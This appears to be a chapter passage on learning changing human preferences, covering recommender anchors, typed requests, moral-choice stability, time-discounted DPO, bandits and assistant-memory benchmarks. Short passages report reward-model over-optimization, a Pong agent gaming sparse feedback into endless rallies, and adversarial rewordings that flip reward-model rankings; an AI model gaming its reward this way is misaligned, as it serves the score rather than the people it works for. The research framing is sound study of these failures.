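A designer could decide how far to trust one signal and work out the other weights from it, instead of choosing every weight. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this with Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. Their trusted signal, which they call an anchor, was the "See less often" button. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

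A hypothetical example shows how an anchor calibrates the other signals. Suppose half of all notifications are valuable, and users click 10% of all notifications but only 4% of those they mark "See less often". If the marked notifications are typical of worthless ones, users click 4% of worthless notifications, so they must click 16% of valuable ones for the overall rate to be 10%. A clicked notification is therefore valuable with probability $16/(16 + 4) = 0.8$.

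The reasoning goes wrong if people click on a notification to find out what it is before they reject it. If they had clicked 15% of the marked notifications, the same arithmetic would give a clicked notification only a 0.25 probability of being valuable. If they had clicked 25%, it would imply that they click −5% of the valuable ones, which is impossible.

Milli and colleagues encountered both problems with data on millions of users. The table shows the probability that a user values a notification, given one action the user took on it, under three models of how the behaviours are related. Each model starts from a probability of 0.5. Negative values are shown as 0.

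| Behaviour | All behaviours independent, given value | Adds steps that Twitter's design requires | Also links clicking and opening to "See less often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The middle model includes rules such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. Twitter didn't require people to open a notification before pressing "See less often", but in practice they were more likely to press it if they had opened the notification first. After the researchers added that link to the model, every behaviour except opting out of notifications raised the probability of value.

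More data would only have made the earlier models' wrong figures more precise. The researchers noticed the mistake because they expected a click to be a good sign. That expectation is reasonable, but it means their own views about what behaviour indicates helped to set the weights, along with the anchor. They also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen.

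The figure for replies shows the limits of the anchor. The model treats a reply as strong evidence of value, yet Milli and colleagues mention that people may reply to something because it angers them. Someone busy arguing with a stranger may never think of pressing "See less often". Similarly, the user who wants long reports may enjoy each clip enough not to reject it and still wish she had watched fewer. The anchor picks up only the kind of dislike that leads people to press the button. A positive anchor isn't obviously better, because people "favourite" tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation, as well as to show they like them.

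Milli and colleagues accept that checking whether the results look sensible isn't enough, and suggest comparing them with survey answers and watching for complaints. Surveys would be especially useful because the platform decides whom to ask, whereas only a few per cent of users on most platforms use such controls. Twitter's model therefore relied largely on the few people who pressed a button to learn what everyone values.

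### Turning a request into a ranking

Even a well-calibrated button can't express a wish for long reports about climate policy that don't make the reader despair. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a system that lets people type such requests and changes their recommendations immediately. It adds a term to the platform's usual score:

$$\text{score}(u, i, r) = \text{score}_{\text{base}}(u, i) + w_{\text{control}} \, v(u, i, r)$$

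Here $r$ is the written request, $v$ is an estimate of how well item $i$ satisfies it for user $u$, and $w_{\text{control}}$ is the weight on the request.

Having a language model estimate $v$ by reading the request alongside every item would be far too slow for a catalogue of millions. So the researchers had one language model write varied requests for films and another score how well particular films matched them, which produced 220,000 examples. They trained a smaller system to turn each request and each film into a list of numbers, so that multiplying the two lists approximates the second model's score. The platform can prepare the films' lists in advance, so it only has to process the request when someone types it.

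In a study, 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, spent eight minutes looking for films with the new system and ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters alone. The researchers set $w_{\text{control}}$ at 0.995.

 With filters alone, past ratings determined the whole ranking, while in the new system they had only a small share of the weight.

| Average result | Requests and filters | Filters only |
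|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences, out of 7 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Sense of control, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations, out of 7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Recommended films already watched | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the system improved satisfaction without reducing engagement. But with 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest fall in engagement. Participants could also see which version let them type requests, and may have rated it higher partly because it was new.

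The study is good evidence that people like being able to describe what they want, but it doesn't test whether the system should have given their requests so much weight. The researchers used a single value of $w_{\text{control}}$, so we can't tell whether 0.5 would have worked better. They also measured interest in films, but not whether participants watched them or were glad they did. A film enthusiast with eight minutes to find ideal recommendations is in a good position to act on her better intentions. She may want something else after a long day at work, when her request and her habits are most likely to conflict.

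Carroll and colleagues note that platforms typically choose such weights by experiment, which would again raise the question of what the experiment should measure. A platform could randomly assign people different weights, as with versions of a chatbot, and follow up with them some weeks later. The follow-up would provide a different kind of evidence from clicks and requests, so it could reveal that a weight was wrong.

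The best weight may also vary between requests. "Never show me war films" needs little interpretation, but one participant in the study kept her request vague on purpose because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for. A system could reasonably give her past ratings more weight when interpreting that request.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest that users could set the weight themselves. This would suit someone who knows that her clicks don't reflect what she wants, and the platform wouldn't have to guess. But the setting would be one more stated preference. If the user who asked for long reports turned it up every morning and down every night, the app would still need a way to choose between the two settings.

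## Telling a changed preference from noise

A system often has only two conflicting answers to the same question, which is too little to reveal a pattern such as a user turning a setting up every morning and down every night. Suppose Alice prefers the first of two meal plans on Monday but the second on Thursday. She may have made a random slip, such as misreading a plan or pressing the wrong button. She may have been tired on Thursday, so that all her answers that day leaned towards whatever took less effort. Or she may have changed her mind because she learned that the first plan lacks something she needs.

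The system's records look the same whether she made a slip, was tired, or changed her mind. Asking again would correct a slip, but asking again on Thursday evening wouldn't correct for tiredness. If she changed her mind, Monday's answer is out of date.

### The same kidney decision, several times over

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often laypeople contradict themselves when choosing which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, number of dependents, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, with an average of about two days between sessions. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions.

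Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Response stability is the share of times a person gives their more common answer to a scenario. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8 for that scenario. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

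Departing from one's usual answer 20% of the time is more inconsistent than it sounds. Someone who chose between two patients by tossing a coin would usually favour one of them by luck over ten showings, so she would depart from her usual answer only about 38% of the time on average. And someone who picks patient A in eight of ten showings gives conflicting answers in 16 of the 45 possible pairs of showings, or 36%.

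Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. A person who picks A five times and then B five times scores 0.5, and so does a person who alternates. The first pattern looks like a change of mind and the second like guesswork.

Model stability is a measure of whether someone's way of deciding has changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then had the models from two sessions predict her choices in 10,000 random comparisons. If $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of predictions on which the models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, model stability is

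$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two models agree 80% of the time, and chance would produce 50% agreement, their stability is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Someone can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a person who decides by years gained on Monday and by dependents on Friday will give the same answer to a repeated scenario if the same patient is ahead on both.

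Agreement between session models fell as the time between sessions grew. The trend was statistically significant but weak, with a rank correlation of −0.12, so the length of the gap explains only about 1% of the variation in how people ranked on agreement.

### How much is measurement error

In a smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed responses from 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. People departed from their usual answer about 10–15% of the time on scenarios that divided the participants, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues later found. They did so 1% of the time or less on scenarios where nearly everyone agreed.

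Boerstler and colleagues also simulated a chooser who applied the same list of rules to every comparison. Models fitted to different sessions of this chooser's answers agreed on only about 88% of comparisons, because 60 answers aren't enough to recover the rules exactly. For real people the figure was about 80%. If real people's choices are about as easy to model, more than half of the disagreement between their models would have appeared even if nobody had changed. Fitting error may also explain some of the model instability in the larger study. But it wouldn't by itself make agreement fall with time, since it should be the same whether two sessions are two days apart or eight.

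Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain much of the instability. In the experiment with 52 people, a window asked participants to confirm every choice, and they changed fewer than 2% of them. On the scenarios that divided people, participants also took longer when they went against their usual choice. In one scenario, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual answers.

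People's answers were least consistent when the fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone may be indifferent between two such patients and pick either, so her answers can vary without any change in her preference. This complicates preference learning because close choices are also the most informative, as with the doctor deciding near her threshold for treatment.

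People also judge chatbot answers inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Verdicts of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on verdicts of "much better", which makes the test cleaner but leaves out close calls. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports inconsistencies in two existing datasets, where some people gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart. This is weaker evidence than a repeated question, because similar items can still differ in ways that matter.

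### Different patterns of change

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median of each measure and looked at how each group's decisions developed. They estimated complexity from how evenly a person's decisions depended on the eight features.

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Session models | People | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Began with fairly simple rules and made them simpler |
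| Steady | Changing | 49 | Began with more complex rules and made them simpler |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Used many features throughout, but changed their relative importance |

Someone whose rules became simpler might weigh years gained, dependents and drinking in the first session, but by the last one almost always choose the patient with more years to gain. Dividing people at the median counts about half as unsteady however consistent the whole sample was, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is.

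The evidence that the last group kept changing its priorities is also weaker than it appears. The researchers added up the changes from one session to the next, and such a total can only rise. This group's total was higher than the others', which is better evidence, but random answers would also make the fitted weights vary between sessions. These people answered faster than the other unsteady group, which suggests that they deliberated less.

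Models each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual models did. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences would be wrong that often.

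Errors that grow over time are better evidence of a real change. For the people who were unsteady on both measures, models trained on their first, third or fourth session became less accurate as the people answered more questions. Slips at a constant rate wouldn't produce that trend, though growing boredom could.

Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. People whose answers were steady showed the largest gap between these ratings and the weights learned from their choices, because they relied on few features but reported using more. The difference between groups was only borderline significant ($p = 0.05$), and the groups didn't differ clearly when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Even people who choose consistently may therefore describe their own rules inaccurately. Or their ratings may include features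 they considered but that rarely changed their choices, and so received little weight.

### Which changes should count

The study recorded that people's answers changed, but not why. People whose rules became simpler may have been tired and stopped reading most of the features, in which case an AI system should probably follow their earlier choices. But they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, and then the later ones are better to follow. Keswani and colleagues accept that both explanations fit. They are similarly unsure about people who kept using many features, who may not have formed settled views yet or may prefer to judge each case as a whole.

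The choices were also hypothetical, and the study lasted days, not years. About two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and those who did may have been more patient.

Even a complete record of why a person's preferences changed would not settle which changes a system should follow. Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from something like reflection or new experience, and arbitrary if it comes from something like fatigue or inattention. Classifying changes by whether the new view is an improvement can make the result depend on the observer's own views. Suppose a participant stops holding patients' past crimes against them. An observer who thinks crimes are irrelevant will probably call this reflection, while one who thinks they matter may attribute it to fatigue.

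It is fairer to judge the change by how it came about. If the participant read about the causes of crime and reconsidered, she was responding to something relevant to the decision and could have stopped at any point. She would probably also stand by her new view if someone explained how she had reached it. If she stopped reading the line about crimes because it was at the bottom of the screen, she probably wouldn't stand by the change.

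These criteria don't settle every case. A new parent couldn't have foreseen her new preferences and can't undo them, but that doesn't make them illegitimate. Tastes in food or music often drift for no reason, and it would be odd for an assistant to demand one. It is reasonable, though, to expect reasons for a decision about who gets a kidney. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still debate which changes are legitimate, and the question is harder when the AI system caused the change.

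Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning what you already wanted from a change in what you value. If Alice finds out that a meal plan contains too much salt for her, her new answer is better evidence of the preference she had all along, and her old answer was a mistake. If she has instead come to care more about animals than convenience, both answers were right when she gave them. An assistant planning next week's meals should use the new answer in either case, but it should conclude that it misunderstood her last year only in the first case.

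### Finding out why an answer changed

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking again under different conditions. If the explanations are as simple as they sound, people should respond roughly as follows:

| Cause of the new answer | Asked again a few minutes later | Asked again after a rest | Shown both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Returns to her usual answer | Gives her usual answer | Rejects the new answer |
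| Fatigue or mood | Repeats the new answer | Returns to her earlier answer | Rejects the new answer once rested |
| Change of mind | Repeats the new answer | Repeats the new answer | Keeps the new answer and can explain it |

Keswani and colleagues repeated scenarios both within and between sessions, which makes part of this comparison possible. Suppose people contradict themselves in 15% of pairs of answers from the same session and 25% of pairs from different sessions. Slips and indifference could account for the 15%, but the other 10 points would need a cause that differs between sessions, such as a mood or a change of mind. The response stability score combines both kinds of repeat, so it can't distinguish contradictions within a session from those between sessions. Moods pass, so a third session when the person is rested would help distinguish a mood from a change of mind.

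Asking for reasons is the most direct method, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of how laypeople reason about the same kidney decisions, questions whether they have stable, well-defined moral preferences to report. People can also invent a reason after choosing. A reason is more credible if it predicts the person's other choices. For example, someone who says she no longer counts past crimes should also choose differently than she did before in other comparisons where one patient has a criminal record.

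Showing people their earlier answer alongside their new one lets them say which they stand by. But some will defend the old answer to seem consistent, while others will assume the newer one is better. Researchers could reduce both pressures by showing the two answers without saying which came first. Someone who still can't choose may be indifferent, in which case the system should record a tie instead of forcing a choice.

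All of this takes people's time, so it makes most sense for decisions with high stakes. An assistant might reasonably ask Alice before dropping a health instruction she has followed for a year, but it doesn't need to interview her whenever she picks a different lunch. Without such a check, a developer has to guess whether to average her answers, treating the differences as noise, or to favour the recent ones, assuming she has changed her mind.

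### When the reward model is unstable

Sometimes a reward model's ranking changes even though the person's preference hasn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that the models had ranked correctly. GPT-4o reworded both answers while keeping their meaning, focusing on the words that most affected the scores, until the ranking reversed or 15 rounds had passed. The ranking reversed for 28% to 64% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. In one example, a reward model switched from preferring a reply that suggested deep breathing instead of alcohol to preferring one that expressed pleasure that the user enjoyed drinking.

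Because the researchers searched for wordings that would cause a reversal, these figures don't show how often ordinary rewording causes one. *reWordBench* (2025) provides some evidence, finding that reward models became much less accurate under natural as well as adversarial changes to the text. If an assistant's estimate of what Alice wants changes after it rephrases its suggestions, the developer should first score the old and new wordings against the same record of her choices. If the ranking reverses, the instability is in the reward model, so asking Alice again won't fix it.

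## Discounting outdated feedback

If Alice has really changed her mind about the two meal plans, Monday's answer no longer describes what she wants, but a standard preference model still counts it as much as Thursday's. The obvious remedy is to give older feedback less weight. Feedback can also become outdated because the AI system has changed, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. For example, people may have judged short recipes from an early version of an assistant that now writes month-long meal plans. Their judgements of the recipes are still correct but are a poor guide to the plans.

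### When the system's outputs have changed

RLHF tends to make its own feedback outdated, because training shifts a language model away from the answers that people ranked and towards ones that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward-model over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people about every version of a model would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in their place. It labelled comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and checked them against the large model's. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When they simply picked the best of many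 answers, the large model's score roughly followed

$$d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, the score would rise to 2.5 at $d = 5$ and fall back to zero at $d = 10$, even though the smaller model's own score kept rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage.

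The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the model's current answers. This mattered even in simple games. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. For Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from recent versions of the model. For Llama 3, in 2024, it ran six rounds of collecting new comparisons and retraining.

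Giving old comparisons less weight is no substitute for this, because it adds no information about the new answers. It can also weaken feedback that is still useful. If people once marked down recipes with missing quantities, the developer still needs those judgements to stop the fault from returning.

A developer can find out which problem she has by showing people some of the old pairs again. If they mostly make the same choices, allowing for ordinary inconsistency, she should keep the old comparisons and add new ones. If they reverse their choices, the old comparisons no longer reflect what people want, and there is a case for discounting them.

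### Weighting comparisons by age

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to preferences that change. Ordinary DPO treats a reversed preference as noise, so if 80 old comparisons favour one kind of answer and 20 new ones favour the opposite, it learns the old preference.

Their method, non-stationary DPO, lets the Bradley-Terry scores depend on time and aims to learn the scores that apply now. It multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

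$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i -\gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\!\left( \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $T$ is the current time step, $t_i$ is the step at which someone made comparison $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The rest is the ordinary DPO loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The newest comparisons, from step $T - 1$, have a weight of 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a comparison 20 steps older has a weight of 0.36, and one 50 steps older has a weight of 0.08. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

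Suppose people make the same number of comparisons at each of 100 steps, and everyone's preferences reverse at step 81. Only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but setting $\gamma$ to 0.95 gives them about 65% of the total weight, so the model learns the new preferences.

Discounting older feedback also makes the estimate noisier. If nobody's preferences had changed, the same weights would make it about as noisy as an estimate based on 39 steps of data instead of 100. A developer therefore has to decide how much extra noise to accept in order to follow changes sooner.

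A sliding window is a cruder method that gives full weight to the most recent steps and ignores everything earlier. It works well if its length matches the time since preferences last changed, but a longer window includes contradictory comparisons and a shorter one discards useful data.

### What the guarantee covers

Son and colleagues prove a limit on how badly their method can do, provided that preferences don't drift too far. If $\theta^*_t$ stands for the settings of the model that would best serve people's preferences at step $t$, they assume that

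$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \rVert_2 \le B_T$$

The sum is the total distance the best settings move. The movement can happen gradually or all at once, but the developer has to know the limit, $B_T$, in advance.

The result concerns regret, which here means how much less reward the trained model earns, judged by current preferences, than the best available model. With $d$ now standing for the number of features the model uses and $n$ for the number of comparisons, they set $\gamma$ to $1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is then very likely to be at most

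$$d \, B_T^{1/2} \, n^{-1/4}$$

For a given amount of drift, a developer needs 16 times as many comparisons to halve this bound, while standard methods for fixed preferences need four times as many to halve theirs.

The bound is more useful for people whose preferences change and then settle than for people whose preferences keep changing. The theorem assumes a steady flow of comparisons, so if preferences also drift at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets larger as data accumulate. The theorem also covers only simplified models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features.

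### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested non-stationary DPO on artificial preferences that stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. It predicted more than 80% of the final preferences correctly for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window of 33 steps, the ideal length here, eventually did about as well but took longer to train. Ordinary DPO did worse than both.

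They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three datasets in which they had simulated a change. The table shows how often the non-stationary and ordinary versions of DPO ranked new pairs of answers correctly.

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions shift gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% for non-stationary DPO, around 55% for ordinary DPO |
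| Labels switch suddenly from one reward model's choices to another's | Non-stationary DPO ahead by up to about 20 points when most labels reversed and the switch came late |
| Labels shift gradually from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety | Non-stationary DPO ahead by more than 10 points |

When the labels didn't change, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn about the change, made little difference.

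These tests simulated changes in preference. The researchers assigned dates to existing questions and answers, then took the old and new labels from different countries or different reward models. The tests show that discounting works when old and new labels conflict and the new ones are right by definition. They don't show how often real preferences change in this way.

The researchers also knew when the changes happened. In the tests where labels switched suddenly from helpfulness to safety, they calculated $\gamma$ from the step at which the switch happened, getting about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer wouldn't know when the switch happened, though the results with artificial preferences suggest that a rough guess may be good enough. The extra noise from discounting may matter more outside these tests, because the training sets contained 10,000 or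 more comparisons, while an assistant learning from one person may have only a few dozen.

*ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) updates old feedback instead of discounting it. It trains a small model to predict how satisfied a user would be with an answer, and periodically uses that model to rescore stored conversations. It blends each new score with the old one, giving the old score more weight when the two differ sharply. This keeps old conversations useful, but it partly replaces the user's reaction at the time with a prediction of how she would react now. Zhang simulated changes in preference by switching between datasets, so this method has also not been tested on people whose preferences changed.

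### Forgetting selectively

Discounting feedback by age weakens all of it, including feedback about preferences that haven't changed. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user whose taste for verbosity flips while her taste for formality stays the same. A system that discounts all her feedback would have to relearn that she likes formal replies.

PEARL is a contextual bandit, a system that repeatedly chooses one option for a user and learns only how she rates that option. A bandit has to balance the reply that looks best against others it knows less about. PEARL chooses the reply with the highest value of

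$$\mu + 4\,\varepsilon\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted rating, $\varepsilon$ is a running average of the system's recent errors for this user, and $\sigma$ is its uncertainty about this kind of reply. To calculate $\sigma$, the system describes the user and the reply with a list of numbers, $g$, and keeps a matrix, $A^{-1}$, that records how much uncertainty remains in each direction:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{g^\top A^{-1} g}$$

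In an ordinary bandit of this type, each rating reduces the uncertainty along $g$, and nothing restores it. After many ratings, the system estimates with little uncertainty that the user likes long replies. If she then comes to prefer short ones, the system is unlikely to try them.

PEARL restores some uncertainty when a rating is surprising. If the error $e$ is larger than the user's running average, and that average is above 0.05, it makes the update

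$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\, e^2\, g g^\top$$

where $\eta$ is normally 0.01. A cap prevents the uncertainty from exceeding its starting level.

Suppose the entries of $A^{-1}$ for verbosity and formality have both fallen from 1 to 0.01, so $\sigma$ is 0.10 in each direction. The average error for this user is 0.1. The system predicts that she will rate a long reply 0.9, but she rates it 0.1. Her rating first lowers the verbosity entry to 0.0099, as any rating would. The error of 0.8 then adds $0.01 \times 0.8^2 = 0.0064$, which brings the entry to 0.0163. Uncertainty about verbosity rises from 0.10 to about 0.13, while uncertainty about formality stays at 0.10.

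The system now has more reason to try a short reply. Its predictions change only when it retrains its neural network, every 1,000 interactions.

The example works because only the reply's length was at issue. If the reply had been both long and formal, $g$ would point partly in each direction, and the update would restore uncertainty about both, because one bad rating doesn't reveal which quality annoyed her. Even in its own example, PEARL is only partly selective, since the surprise also raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.59, which makes the system more likely to try unfamiliar replies of every kind.

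Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy estimate that if about 5 of the model's 128 directions are out of date, forgetting equally in all 128 adds roughly 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary.

### Testing selective forgetting

The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept 5,011 interactions in which a person had rated four replies and the ratings differed widely. They trained the system on part of the data, then reversed all the ratings given by some users, so that those users' favourite replies became their lowest-rated. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the interactions.

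| Share of users reversed | PEARL | PEARL without restored uncertainty | Always choosing the highest predicted rating | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.537 |

When half the users reversed, PEARL beat greedy selection, which always chooses the reply with the highest predicted rating, by 4.0 points out of 100. It beat the next-best neural bandit, which was PEARL without the restoring step, by 2.5 points. The restoring step therefore added 2.5 points, but it added only 0.2 when a quarter of users reversed. With no reversals, PEARL and greedy selection did about equally well.

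These results are weaker evidence for selective forgetting than they seem. In the example, one of a user's tastes changes and another stays the same, but the test reversed all of a user's ratings. The change was partial only because other users' ratings stayed the same. A better test would reverse users' ratings for length and keep their ratings for formality unchanged.

The results also depend on the system making ten passes over the same interactions, which averaged only about three per user. A real user whose taste has changed won't repeat the same few conversations ten times while the system adapts. After a single pass with half the users reversed, PEARL led greedy selection by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.118$). With a quarter reversed, greedy selection led by 1.3 points.

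In another test, 75% of users changed over the first three passes and then settled. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy selection, but only 0.2 points ahead of the version without the restoring step. Most of its advantage over greedy selection came from exploring more when its predictions were poor, not from choosing what to forget.

Uniform forgetting did badly on PRISM. With half the users reversed, the best sliding window averaged 0.560, barely better than chance, and uniform discounting averaged 0.614 at best, no better than leaving out the restoring step. Son and colleagues found that discounting helps, but their method discounts the comparisons from which a model learns preferences. The uniform discounting in the PRISM test affected only the system's uncertainty, so the two results may not conflict. PEARL's neural network also learns from only the latest 2,000 ratings, which is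 a kind of sliding window.

### Outdated preferences in an assistant's memory

Even without retraining, an assistant with a memory can act on an outdated preference, because it may retrieve something a user said months ago. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice that such a preference has changed. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, without saying so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant should give her a framework.

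The researchers used language models to write six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Life events changed some users' preferences, and the conversations mentioned the events but not the changes. Later conversations often reflected the new preferences. The test has 4,245 questions, each with five possible replies. Where a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually fitted the old preference.

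The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. On average, 29.2% of errors fitted the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. All 25 models leaned towards the old preference, but only slightly, and they did badly on unchanged preferences too.

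Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test that separates remembering from inferring. They asked two newer models 200 questions, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could often use a stated change, but they struggled to infer it from events.

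Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8% when it was given only the ten most recent turns instead of the full history.

An assistant could also infer a change too quickly. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned experience might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. Between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale in only 17.5% of 470 cases. Some of that movement may just be the usual inconsistency when people answer the same question twice. An assistant that assumed a broad change of taste after every new experience would usually be wrong.

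*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies outdated circumstances more than outdated preferences. For example, a user says she cycles to work, then mentions months later that she has broken her leg. The assistant should realise that it no longer makes sense to suggest cycling to work. The test contains 400 such scenarios, with three kinds of prompt for each: a direct question, a question that assumes the old situation still holds, and an ordinary request, such as planning the week's commute.

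Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall. When the new and old facts were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, the model recognised the change in 92% of direct questions. When a question was worded as if nothing had changed, the model corrected that assumption only 30% of the time. Most of the specialised memory systems scored below 10% overall. One of them, LightMem, often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it.

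Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks old entries whenever new information arrives. It keeps each entry, replaces it, marks it as outdated or records that the current situation is unknown. Like PEARL, it is designed to revise only what the new evidence affects. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. But every scenario in the test contains an outdated memory, so an assistant that discarded too much would lose few points. *HorizonBench* is better at detecting this problem because 41% of its questions concern preferences that haven't changed.

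Both tests use invented users. *AlpsBench* (2026), which draws on real conversations, also reports that models have difficulty with changing preferences.

### Whether newer is better

These methods and tests assume that an assistant should serve the user's latest preference, so an assistant that followed every passing impulse could do well by all of their measures. Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important, and they measure success on labels from the final step. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy score replies by the reversed ratings. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), another test of assistant memory, defines following the newer of two preferences as the correct behaviour and has a grader check whether the assistant did so.

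Recent choices are often a better guide than older ones, such as when someone has learned something relevant, moved to another city or grown tired of a style of music. A system that follows the latest preference also lets people change their minds without having to justify themselves.

But age is a poor measure of whether a statement still holds. Someone who mentions a nut allergy once has no reason to keep repeating it. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, feedback reflecting that allergy would have a weight of 0.006 after 100 steps, even though the allergy hasn't changed. A broken leg, by contrast, makes the cycling memory unusable for a few months. The older preference may well return when the leg heals, so an assistant should set that memory aside rather than delete it.

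Discounting older choices also doesn't account for the conditions in which someone made them. A decision someone made calmly in the morning isn't worse evidence than one they made while tired that evening just because it came first. If people who saw their old and new choices without the dates usually endorsed the newer one for music but the older one for diet, a single discount rate would be wrong for at least one of those domains.

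Suppose Alice's assistant treats her original instruction as one comparison in favour of healthy food and her request for fast food, 20 steps later, as one comparison against it. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the instruction has a weight of 0.36 and the request has a weight of 1. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model then gives a probability of $1/1.36$, or about 74%, that she prefers fast food. Repeating her resolution would help only for a while, because a new order for fast food outweighs five choices of healthy food combined once they are all at least 32 steps older.

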